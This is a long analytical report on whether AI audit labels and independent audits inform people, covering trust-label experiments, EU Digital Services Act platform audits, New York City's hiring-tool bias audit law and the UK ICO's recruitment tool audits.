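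An audit label signals that someone qualified has read a system's documentation, so users don't have to read it themselves. In an early study of such labels, *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) conducted 12 interviews and surveyed 302 people. Labels increased people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially where the stakes were high. Labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about performance were harder to address.

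*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. Its three experiments used a fictional AI called MyJob that decides which job applicants get an interview. In the first, with 128 people, a simple "trustworthy AI" label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale and intention to use it by 1.1. In the second, with 232 people, the same label raised trust in competence by about 2 points, and a version that also listed seven general principles of trustworthy AI raised it by about 2.6. The principles come from an EU expert group and would be the same for any certified system, so the text that added the extra half point contained nothing specific about MyJob.

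The researchers had recruited both groups largely through social media. Their third experiment is more convincing because its 846 participants were chosen to represent the UK population, and it found smaller effects. The label raised trust by roughly 0.8 to 1 point, about as much for an AI judging job applications as for one recommending music. This may still overstate the benefit, because the comparison group read that the system "has not received a certification label", which could make any system look suspicious. People who had seen one system with a label also trusted the next, unlabelled one less, which would penalise a good system whose owner couldn't afford an audit.

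Other experiments found no such increase. In the FinBot study by Tausch and colleagues, trust was 3.16 out of 5 without any assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the mathematical proof. People entrusted FinBot with about €52,000, €54,000 and €56,000 respectively. Neither the differences in trust nor those in money were statistically significant. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) also found that seals generally had no effect, except that trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals for mathematical verification, the kind they understood least.

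The wording of the labels may explain part of the disagreement. The text about FinBot's certificate stated that certification did not ensure that FinBot functions correctly. De Almeida and colleagues told people that a panel of experts had verified MyJob against criteria for trustworthy AI, with no similar caution. If so, an honest statement of what an audit covers removes much of the label's effect on trust. But the studies also differ in country, task and sample, and nobody seems to have tested the caution on its own.

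### Whether seals raise trust in the right systems

Because MyJob does not exist, the experiments on it can't show whether anyone should have trusted it. To test whether a seal helps people trust the right systems, researchers have to vary both the seal and the quality of the system. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, describes an academic experiment of the same title that varied both. In it, 644 people used an AI that identifies bacterial infestations. Some versions were reliable and some weren't, and some of each carried a certificate.

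Before using the system, when they could not yet tell a reliable version from an unreliable one, people trusted certified versions more (an average score of 3.53 compared with 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. After they had used it, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the AI had been. A certified system that performed badly violated people's expectations more than an uncertified one, and this lowered their trust. Oddly, the certificate also helped users of the unreliable version follow its advice when the advice was correct. This summary is thin evidence, but the pattern is plausible. *That's another doom I haven't thought about (2025)*, a study of labels on AI-generated images, likewise found that people's trust in labels is fragile when some labels turn out to be wrong.

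People need feedback to correct misplaced trust, and many people affected by AI systems get none. A rejected loan applicant sees one decision and never learns whether she would have repaid. Any trust she places in a certificate on the bank's notice will probably last, even if the bank doesn't deserve it.

How much a loan applicant can learn from an audit seal depends on how accurately auditors distinguish good systems from bad ones. Suppose that 70 of 100 lending systems give truthful, understandable reasons for their decisions and 30 do not. If auditors certify 90% of the good systems and 60% of the bad ones, 81 systems get a seal, and 63 of those are good. A certified system is then good 78% of the time, compared with 70% for a system picked at random. If auditors certify 95% of both kinds, the seal provides no information, though applicants might trust it just as much. Researchers can't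 distinguish these cases by experimenting on users, because the cases differ in the auditors' accuracy.

### A comprehension test an auditor could run

An auditor could use methods from these experiments to test the bank's notices. The numbers below are invented, and someone other than the bank would set the real ones in advance.

The auditor recruits 600 people by letter, telephone and email, all of whom applied for a loan in the past six months, including some whom the bank refused. All of them see the file of an invented applicant, and a random 400 also see the notice. The other 200 show how much people can work out without it. The auditor models several invented applicants on refusals drawn at random from the bank's logs, so the bank can't pick easy cases.

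Participants can keep the notice in front of them while they answer four questions:

- In your own words, why did the bank refuse this person?
- Which of these four changed applications would the bank approve?
- Here is another person's file and notice. Is anything wrong?
- What could the applicant do if she disagreed, and by when?

The auditor runs the changed applications through the bank's model beforehand, so the correct answer to the prediction question doesn't depend on the bank's account of its model. For the error question, half of the notices contain a planted mistake, such as debt payments of €1,700 when the file shows €1,100. The other half are correct, so the auditor can also identify people who object to every notice. An auditor who wants to ask whether the notice was clear can do so at the end, and should report those answers separately.

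Suppose an audit requires that at least 70% of applicants can answer the prediction question. To allow for chance, the auditor requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 70%. With 400 readers, at least 298 (74.5%) must answer correctly. Each of the other questions needs its own pass mark, because a notice can explain a refusal well but make the appeals procedure hard to find.

The group without the notice is included so that a notice doesn't pass merely because people already know the answer. If 300 of the 400 readers answer correctly, the notice passes. But if 45% of the people without the notice also choose the right answer, because they already know that banks dislike debt, the notice has raised the share of correct answers only from 45% to 75%. That is 30 of a possible 55 percentage points, or about 55% of the possible improvement. Mayne and colleagues used the same kind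 of score for AI explanations. A regulator could require a score of at least 50%.

A notice can pass overall even when most readers in one group don't understand it. Suppose 40 of the 400 readers speak the notice's language as a second language, and 18 of them answer correctly, compared with 281 of the other 360. The notice passes with 299 correct answers, although fewer than half of the second-language readers understood it. The auditor should report results for such groups separately and recruit more people from them, since 40 readers are too few for a precise result.

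Ordinary online samples often exclude the people most likely to have trouble. Ventura and colleagues accepted only people who were fluent in English, had normal colour vision and used a desktop computer. Those criteria were reasonable for an experiment with coloured images, but a bank also sends notices to people who are blind, have dyslexia or read everything on a phone. An auditor needs to test the notice in the ways these people read it, including with a screen reader. Watching ten of them try to read it may teach the auditor more than adding a hundred people to the main sample.

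The test also can't reproduce the stress of a real refusal. Participants paid to read about an invented applicant have time, aren't worried about their own money, and always open the notice. Real applicants may stop reading at the word "unfortunately". The auditor could get a more realistic measure by telephoning a few dozen people a week after the bank has refused them and asking what reason they remember. These calls would probably still overstate how many people understood, because those who agree to talk may be calmer than those who hang up.

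## What two rounds of EU platform audits found

The Digital Services Act has produced the largest body of compulsory independent audits that cover algorithmic transparency and plain language. Nineteen platforms and search engines published a first round of reports in late 2024, and 23 published a second round a year later. Each audit covers a whole service. The auditor of a video platform, for example, checks how the company handles complaints, labels advertisements and cooperates with regulators, as well as the AI that ranks the videos. In the second round, Google's auditor examined 352 obligations across five services. Of the roughly 70 obligations per service, only a handful concern how the service explains its algorithms or how clearly it writes its terms.

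### How the auditors work

The first-round audits that Solarova and colleagues examined follow the accountants' assurance standard, ISAE 3000, which gives auditors several ways to gather evidence. For a video platform's published list of ranking factors, they might include:

- inspection, such as reading the list, the design documents and samples of the ranking code
- observation, such as watching an engineer update the list after a change to the model
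- inquiry, which usually means interviewing managers
- confirmation, such as asking an outside contractor whether it really received the instructions that the platform says it sent
- re-performance, such as repeating the platform's own comparison of the list with the model

The auditor can use these methods on the platform's controls or on the disclosure itself. A control is an internal procedure, such as a rule that nobody may change the ranking model without updating the public list. If the control worked all year, the auditor has good reason to think the list was accurate all year. If it didn't, the auditor has to compare the list with the model directly, which accountants call substantive testing. Solarova and colleagues point out that these methods come from financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, whereas platforms keep retraining their recommender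 systems on new data.

Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) opens with a report by Google's management on which obligations the company has met, followed by the accountants' report. The second-round audit of the Google Play app store (Google, 2025) has the same order. KPMG (2025) studied the first-round reports and found that most had a similar structure, with detailed test procedures and a conclusion for each article of the law. Some companies state the level of confidence on the cover. The cover of Apple's *Independent Audit on the App Store* (2025), for example, reads "Reasonable Assurance Report".

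An auditor also has to decide how serious a problem must be to justify a negative opinion. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) sets out the threshold, which Ernst & Young (EY) kept the same throughout Google's second-round audits. An obligation fails if a control worked for less than 95% of the period or if the error rate was above 5%. In a one-year audit, 5% of the period is about 18 days. Other serious problems can also count towards a failure.

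This works fairly well for things an auditor can count. EY looked at 30 decisions that Google Maps, Google Play and Google Shopping had made on reports of illegal content. Two of the replies (6.7%) did not explain how to challenge the decision, so EY gave a negative opinion. With only 30 cases, chance strongly affects the result. A service that leaves this information out of 10% of its replies has an 18% chance of producing at most one bad reply in 30 and staying under the threshold, while a service that leaves it out of only 2% has a 12% chance of producing two or more and failing.

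A 5% error is much harder to define for an explanation of a recommender system. It could mean that 5% of the ranking factors are missing, that 5% of readers misunderstand the text, or that the page was out of date for 18 days of the year. Only the last clearly fits EY's wording.

### What the opinions add up to

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the 23 second-round reports with the first round. On individual obligations, positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, positive opinions with comments fell from 17% to 15%, and negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG has an interest in concluding that audit outcomes are improving, because it performs such audits itself, including TikTok's in the first round, and offers companies advice on complying with the DSA. But the counts come from public documents, so anyone can check them.

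The share of services with a negative overall opinion hardly changed, from 84% in 2024 to 83% (19 of 23) in 2025. Under the European Commission's rules, a single negative conclusion on any obligation makes the whole opinion negative. Google complains that this gives an inaccurate view of how well a service complies. The complaint is reasonable, because readers can learn very little about which platforms explain themselves well when most services get the same overall opinion.

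The figures for individual obligations are more informative, but they also need some care because four of the 23 services were new in the second round. One of them, the pornography site Stripchat, got a positive opinion on every obligation. If all four had done that and the other 19 had not changed, the share of positive opinions would have risen from 72% to about 77%, assuming a similar number of obligations for each service. So at least part of the rise to 79% must come from services that went through both rounds.

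KPMG's averages also seem to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, since the other three kinds of opinion already add up to 100%. Suppose a service has 70 obligations, and an auditor who judged them all would give 56 positive opinions (80%), 8 with comments and 6 negative (8.6%). If the auditor instead reaches no conclusion on four of the six negative ones, the positive share rises to 85% and the negative share falls to 3.0%, even though the service is the same.

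For transparency in particular, the results vary widely by the type of disclosure.

| What the platform has to do | Negative opinions, 2024 | Negative opinions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All audited obligations | 11% | 6% |
| Explain recommender systems and offer choices (Articles 27 and 38) | 13–25% | 0% |
| Give reasons to users whose content it restricts (Article 17.1) | 26% | 5% |
| Tell people who report illegal content what it decided and how to challenge it (Article 16.5) | 15% | 43% |
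| Publish regular reports on content moderation (Article 15.1) | 31% | 22% |

Platforms did worst on replies to individual people and best on general explanations of algorithms. This may be partly because the requirements for replies are easier to fail. An auditor can count the replies that arrive late or leave out the appeal procedure. For a recommender system, there is only one general description to assess, and if it is vague, the auditor has to argue that it is too vague.

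The results for Article 14, on terms and conditions, fit this explanation. In 2025, 22% of services got a negative opinion on the summary of their terms, and 22% got one on publishing the terms in all the required languages. None got a negative opinion on the paragraph that requires clear, plain and intelligible language; 74% got a positive one, and the rest got comments or no conclusion. Most of the problems KPMG lists under Article 14 are missing or late documents. The closest to a comprehension problem is that some platforms announced changes to their terms unclearly. Auditors probably have no agreed way to fail a text for being hard to understand, since it seems unlikely that platforms are better at writing clearly than at publishing a summary.

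Auditors gave 70% of services a positive opinion on the main parameters of their recommender systems and gave 30% comments. Many of the comments were about weighting, because platforms name the factors but give too little detail about how they rank them. Article 27 requires platforms to give the reasons for the relative importance of their main parameters, so an auditor could reasonably have treated the lack of detail as a breach.

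KPMG writes that about half of the services moved from a negative opinion on recommender systems to a positive one with comments. That can't be right if no more than 25% had a negative opinion in the first round. KPMG attributes those negative opinions to insufficient controls, but adds that in 2025 no service had controls mature enough for an auditor to rely on them alone. It doesn't explain why the negative opinions disappeared while the controls were still fairly weak.

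### How auditors checked the controls for users

Understanding the basis for an audit opinion requires reading the test procedures. Solarova and colleagues did this for four first-round reports, about 180 pages in all. EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. The researchers compared the reports on three topics (users' control over recommender systems, advertising to minors, and advertising based on sensitive personal data), for a total of 12 comparisons.

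The law requires platforms that offer several ways of ranking content to let users choose between them. In a behavioural test of YouTube, EY inspected the recommendations before and after changing the options, and concluded that the user's choice influenced the main parameters. The public report doesn't show how large the effect was. An option that changed only one of 20 recommended videos would have an influence, but most people would never notice it.

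For Facebook and Instagram, EY reported that users could select and change their preferred option at any time and that the function was easy to reach. EY used nearly identical wording for the two services, although people use them differently.

KPMG's auditors reported that they could not establish whether TikTok's options had worked properly throughout the audit period, because they lacked enough evidence to assess all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems. TikTok got a negative conclusion on this point, while the other services got positive ones. KPMG seems to have asked a harder question, so the difference may not mean that TikTok's controls were worse than Facebook's.

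Solarova and colleagues found similar differences on advertising to minors. Platforms must not show ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. EY wrote that it had validated how YouTube separates minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure. For Facebook and Instagram, it accepted a definition that treats users' stated age as reasonably certain. Meta, which owns both, had stopped showing any ads to users it identified as minors, but a 12-year-old who claims to be 30 would still see ads.

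To audit TikTok's handling of sensitive data in advertising, KPMG tested whether the platform's moderation system blocked ads that used forbidden keywords. An advertiser could reach the same people through their viewing habits without using those words. For YouTube, EY relied on advertisers being limited to a list of permitted targeting options, and for Meta's services, it relied on contracts that made advertisers responsible for the data.

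The study covers four of the eight social media platforms in the first round, and the researchers could read only the public versions of the reports. The confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. The researchers also favour a different kind of audit, which tests the algorithm with simulated users, and they acknowledge that this focus on technical depth may affect how they judged the reports. These limits don't account for the contrast between Facebook and TikTok, because the researchers took it from the auditors' own words. They also note that the audits didn't examine whether users understand the options or notice any change after using them.

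### Whose reading of the law

The reports usually don't explain what the auditor thinks the law requires. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the first-round reports and expected to find the auditors' interpretations of vague terms. EY's audit of Facebook instead repeats the text of the law as the audit criteria and adds "Management's definition" where Meta had supplied one. EY's contract with Meta excludes opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no case where EY rejected Meta's definition as inadequate.

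Article 38 requires an option to see a feed that isn't based on profiling. Campaign groups had complained that on Facebook and Instagram this choice did not last, so users would have to keep making it. EY raised no objection. Meta meets the criterion if it only has to provide the option, but an auditor who had first worked out the option's purpose would probably have checked whether it stays selected.

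The rules give the auditors some support. The Commission's regulation on DSA audits requires platforms to share their own benchmarks with auditors, and requires auditors to base the audit criteria on that information. Accountants can also reasonably argue that courts should interpret the law, and that audit opinions would be less consistent if each firm used its own interpretation. Holznagel replies that a platform's benchmarks may provide a way to measure compliance but can't determine what the law means. Otherwise, the auditor would only check whether the company follows its own interpretation. He accepts that audits would become more subjective and sees this as an advantage, because several parties would then offer competing views of what the law requires.

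Holznagel's argument is more convincing, partly because audit firms are allowed to pool their expertise and could bring in lawyers. But publishing management's definitions has been useful, because outsiders can now dispute numbers that used to be internal rules. Facebook interprets "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours, and it considers a user to post illegal content "frequently" at seven infringements in a year. Holznagel considers the second threshold generous to infringers.

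Holznagel also criticises how little the auditors tested. EY wrote that it had inspected "a submission" and the automatic reply to check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content. The audit report doesn't describe tests with different devices or types of user, or any unsuccessful attempts. By contrast, testers under an earlier German law on illegal content sent platforms many reports and watched how the platforms responded.

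### No assurance on the algorithms

In its audit of YouTube, EY says it gives no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn contain similar statements. EY explains that algorithms may not consistently work as intended and may contain the biases of their programmers. Holznagel calls this a white flag, and argues that an auditor who suspects an algorithm of behaving unpredictably has a reason to test it.

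The criticism is slightly too broad, because EY also reported inspecting the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system and finding that the main parameters matched those Google had published. EY therefore checked a statement about the algorithm, even though it refused to vouch for the algorithm itself. Financial auditors similarly approve a company's accounts without endorsing its business strategy.

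The comparison does not work for establishing which parameters matter most. Code can show that a system uses watch history, language and location, but the importance of each usually depends on what the model learned from data and on how people use the service. A parameter can appear in the code and hardly ever change a recommendation. An auditor who gives no assurance on how the system operates therefore cannot easily confirm that the published parameters are the most significant ones, as Article 27 requires.

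Under the Commission's regulation, auditors have to test algorithmic systems only if they still have reasonable doubts after their other checks. Holznagel thinks the available research, press coverage and whistleblower reports should have given them such doubts about systemic risks. Such evidence could also raise doubts about transparency. When researchers find that TikTok tells an account it has commented on similar videos when it has never commented on anything, an auditor has grounds to test TikTok's explanations.

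Excluding algorithms from the audit will make even less sense for chatbots. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and ChatGPT has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the additional obligations (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). Nearly everything that users see on ChatGPT comes from a language model, so if its auditor also declines to vouch for algorithmic systems, the audit opinion will cover little of what people use.

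### Where the Commission is investigating

In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations because the Commission was investigating the company. These obligations included writing terms in clear language and giving users reasons when restricting their content. KPMG similarly gave no conclusion on six of TikTok's obligations.

EY explained that an investigation might produce significant evidence against Meta, so it could not be sure that its own evidence was sufficient. It also said that Meta had cooperated fully and had not limited the auditor's work. The caution is understandable, because a positive opinion could embarrass the auditor a few months later if the Commission found a breach, while a negative one could hurt the client in a case with large fines at stake.

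Holznagel argues that nothing in Article 37 allows auditors to skip an obligation for this reason. A published report can omit sensitive information, but the auditor can still do the work. FTI Consulting reached a conclusion for X during an investigation, so it is possible to do so. Reasonable assurance never required auditors to rule out that someone else might later find more evidence, and they could hardly give an opinion on anything if it did.

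A disclaimer is better than a positive opinion that the auditor doesn't believe, but if auditors disclaim whenever there is an investigation, readers lose their view on the points that worry regulators most. In November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's recommender system had a harmful "rabbit hole effect" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that this refers to sequences of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission thinks TikTok did not properly assess and reduce the risk, which Articles 34 and 35 require it to do. In 2024, KPMG had given no conclusion on the main parts of both articles. The Commission's finding is preliminary, and nobody can know what KPMG would have concluded,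 but a conclusion could have given the public some information about these risks two years earlier.

Auditors also disagree about how ongoing investigations should affect the overall opinion. KPMG reports that in the second round, auditors gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion and X a negative one, in each case because of the number of ongoing investigations.

### One comment on Google Maps

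In Google's second-round audit, EY found that Google had published the complete list of main parameters for the recommender system behind the Google Maps community feed, and that it complied with Article 27(1) in all material respects. But the published text described one parameter, "recency", only as "recommendations based on your preferences and past activities". EY recommended naming recency explicitly, so its opinion was positive with comments.

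This finding is useful because a person reading about preferences and past activities would have no reason to think that newer posts get priority. An outsider might have suspected it from watching the feed, but an auditor with access to the system's documentation can check it much more easily. It is odd that EY considered the list complete when the description of one parameter didn't identify the parameter.

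After an audit, platforms have to publish an implementation report stating how they will carry out each recommendation or why they won't. In its report, Google promised to assess the information about the community feed and, pending that assessment, to change the text so that it mentions recency explicitly. EY had recommended doing this between 28 August and 31 December 2025. Google wrote that it was working to meet the deadline, but the report doesn't include the new wording or confirm that Google had published it.

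If Google made the change, users can now find out that recency matters, though not necessarily how much it matters compared with their preferences. EY said it recommended the change so that Google would describe its parameters consistently. Neither EY's recommendation nor Google's response mentions checking whether users understand the revised text. A comprehension test could have asked readers whether a new post or an older one on a favourite topic would appear first.

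For comparison, Google Shopping got a negative opinion under Article 14 because just one document, its product ratings policy, lacked a proper summary. That probably affects far fewer people than misunderstanding how a feed works, but an auditor can confirm that a summary is missing without judging how readers would understand the text.

### Better disclosure, better paperwork or gentler auditing

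The rise in positive opinions could mean that platforms disclose more, that they document their work better, or that auditors have become less strict. KPMG compared the audit reports, not the disclosures themselves, so its figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some disclosure has clearly improved. Of Google's 21 negative findings in the second round, 11 concerned problems that it had already fixed during the audit year, and nine of those dated from the first audit. They still counted as negative because the service had been in breach for part of the period. Google Maps, for example, published one set of terms in only three official EU languages until April 2025 and then in all 24. This helps people who read only Polish or Greek, and it may also improve the third-round figures. However, terms available in a reader's own language may still be hard to understand.

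There is also good evidence that the audits improved paperwork. Google points out that a negative conclusion can be about how a service documents its compliance. EY's recommendations to Google on assessing and reducing systemic risks are all about documentation, wording, templates or tracking. Google responded to one by going back to wording it had used in 2023. Better records can make the next audit more reliable, because the auditor has something to check. But a platform can also get more positive opinions this way without changing anything its users see.

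It is harder to tell whether auditors became more lenient. Each company chooses and pays its auditor, and DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) notes that X replaced its auditor after receiving relatively critical opinions. But negative opinions on replies to people who report illegal content nearly tripled, so auditors don't seem to have become lenient about everything. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service. This change may look larger than it was because Wikipedia's auditor judged whole articles of the law, and KPMG then counted each verdict once for every obligation in the article.

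For recommender systems, paperwork seems the most likely explanation for much of the change, since weak controls had caused the earlier negative opinions and the comments on weighting remained. A researcher could test this by removing the dates from the explanations that platforms published in 2024 and 2025 and trying both versions on users. If users predicted the recommendations no better with the newer text, the improvement in the audit opinions would not reflect better explanations.

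The third round of reports had begun to appear by the end of November 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, wrote on 1 December that some documents were still unpublished, so it is too early to calculate comparable totals. Most companies now measure their protection of children against guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, which gives auditors a benchmark that the platforms didn't write. FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's arguments against site-wide age checks and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors. FTI had reached the same conclusion a year earlier, so the guidelines can't be the only reason, but they should make such a verdict easier to defend.

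Scott and Jahangir describe the risk assessments and audits as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their publication, Tech Policy Press, has built an AI search tool to help people navigate these documents.

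## Audits of hiring tools and public-sector algorithms

Platform audits mostly check descriptions that are the same for every user. People who apply for a job or a student grant are more interested in what a system did with their own application. In New York City, private firms audit hiring tools for the employers that use them. The UK's data protection regulator has audited companies that sell recruitment software, and public audit offices examine how governments use algorithms.

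### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that plays a large part in choosing people for jobs or promotions, for example by scoring or ranking them. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer can use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

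The auditor, who must be independent, compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores instead of accepting or rejecting people, the share that scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 120 of 300 men (40%) and 60 of 200 women (30%), the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75.

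Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory and deserves a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has complied with it and can keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the notice must identify the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses and tell candidates that they can request another selection process or an accommodation. DLA Piper calls this a right to opt out. But the employer doesn't have to grant the request unless another law requires it, for instance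 because the candidate has a disability, so most candidates who object to the tool can only decide not to apply.

A bias audit is useful for detecting discrimination, but it doesn't explain why a particular applicant was rejected. A rejected applicant can't tell from an impact ratio of 0.75 for women whether the tool marked her down for a gap in her work history or a missing qualification, and Local Law 144 doesn't entitle her to a reason.

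The city's rules also leave much of the method to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Employers can leave certain time periods out of the data if they disclose this. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, so they and their auditors usually can't see the training data or how the software works. An auditor can still calculate impact ratios from a spreadsheet of past results without running the tool.

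### How many reports job seekers could find

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a motivated job seeker could find employers' audit reports and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents from 391 employers. Most of these employers had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. Each student spent up to 30 minutes searching an employer's website and its pages on two job sites.

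The searches and a later email survey turned up audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Eleven employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice. The notice count is probably too low, because employers can send notices directly to applicants and the students didn't apply for any jobs.

Two of the 26 employers that answered the survey supplied audit reports that the students had not found. Students who ran out of time had clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average. Some employers had put the documents in the website's footer, and others in a careers FAQ or behind a drop-down menu, often among privacy notices and diversity reports. Of the documents that students thought might be audit reports, only 31% were.

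Ordinary applicants would probably do worse, since these students had training and knew what they were looking for. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

### Why a missing report proves little

Wright and colleagues explain why the 5% figure does not mean that the other 95% of employers broke the law. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of a human. For example, an employer that gives a program's CV score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each needs an audit, but one that uses the same program and weights all three equally does not. Outsiders can't see the weights, and each employer decides for itself whether it is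 covered.

An employer without a public report may therefore have broken the law, but it may also use no such tool, have judged its tool out of scope, still be looking for an auditor, or have put the report where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning the public can't tell whether a missing document is a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied to the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City to comply.

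The true compliance rate is unknown because it depends on how many employers used a tool covered by the law. If 10% of the 267 employers with vacancies in the city used one, about 27 should have published a report, and the 14 reports would mean that roughly half complied. If 60% used one, about 160 should have published, and the rate would be about 9%. Both estimates assume that every employer that published had to, but one posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

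The city could reduce this uncertainty fairly cheaply by requiring any employer that uses software to assess candidates to publish a short statement of whether the law applies and why. Some employers would give bad reasons, but DCWP would at least have a stated reason to check.

### The results that employers published

Of 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and experts for a companion study. Wright and colleagues report that interviewees from the audit industry said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule. Several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law but declined to publish the audit.

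Employers have a financial reason to withhold unfavorable audit results. The fine for a violation is $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year if the city counts one violation per day. A published ratio below 0.8 could help federal regulators or private litigants bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. The study also found that one employer had taken down its report before the searches began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it didn't reply when the researchers asked.

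Interviews can't establish how common unpublished audits are, and auditors may remember their worst cases best. But the gap between what auditors described and what employers published is large enough that the public reports are not a reliable basis for estimating how biased hiring tools are. The reports also left out 20% of the impact ratios because the groups were small, which the rules allow for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for indigenous people.

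Even a candidate who found a report would have learned little from it. The 18 employers posted 13 different reports between them, because some posted the same report as their vendor. The reports were typically tables of rates and ratios with minimal explanation. The researchers judged that none explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. Only three notices mentioned what types of data the tool used.

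### The audit of the enforcement agency

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, an elected official whose office audits state and local government, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

DCWP had relied mainly on complaints. To test how complaints were handled, the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline and asked about hiring tools. Operators misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. DCWP had received very few complaints and had not looked into why. Misrouted calls are one likely reason. Another is that candidates who never received a notice may not know they have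 anything to complain about.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells such audits, the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. No court or agency has ruled on the 17, so some may turn out not to be violations. But DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so the Comptroller is more likely to be right about many of them.

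The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union. DCWP was therefore checking only employers that had published audits, and missed those that had hidden an unfavourable one. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's office concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely attempts it.

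DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix how it handles complaints, consult technical experts and ask for demonstrations of the tools. Citing limited resources, it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is a weak defence because it had mostly looked at employers that had published their audits.

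The main change in 2026 was at DCWP itself. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a Research and Analytics Division. Algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities, and the law firm advises companies to list the employment decision tools they use. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described Levine's AI strategy as emphasising enforcement of existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, so a more active DCWP could find out which employers have unpublished audits.

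### The UK regulator's recruitment audits

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, audited companies that develop or provide recruitment tools. This gave it access to the people who knew how the tools worked, whereas New York's law puts its duties on employers. The audits ran from August 2023 to May 2024 and covered software that finds candidates, screens applications or scores interviews. They excluded generative AI and biometric tools, such as those that detect emotions in video interviews.

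The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the other 3%. That acceptance rate is high, but the companies had agreed to be audited, and refusing a recommendation from a regulator that can fine them is risky. Acceptance also doesn't show that the companies carried out the recommendations. The ICO followed up with certain companies that had significant outstanding problems, and confirmed only that they had "undertaken work towards implementing" the recommendations.

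The findings were fairly critical of how companies informed candidates. Several privacy policies mentioned AI only in very broad terms, if at all. Companies didn't always tell people when they used their data to train AI or guessed their gender and ethnicity from their names. One company's tool scored written answers to interview questions. The company's privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiter's policy, which referred them back, so neither explained what happened to their answers.

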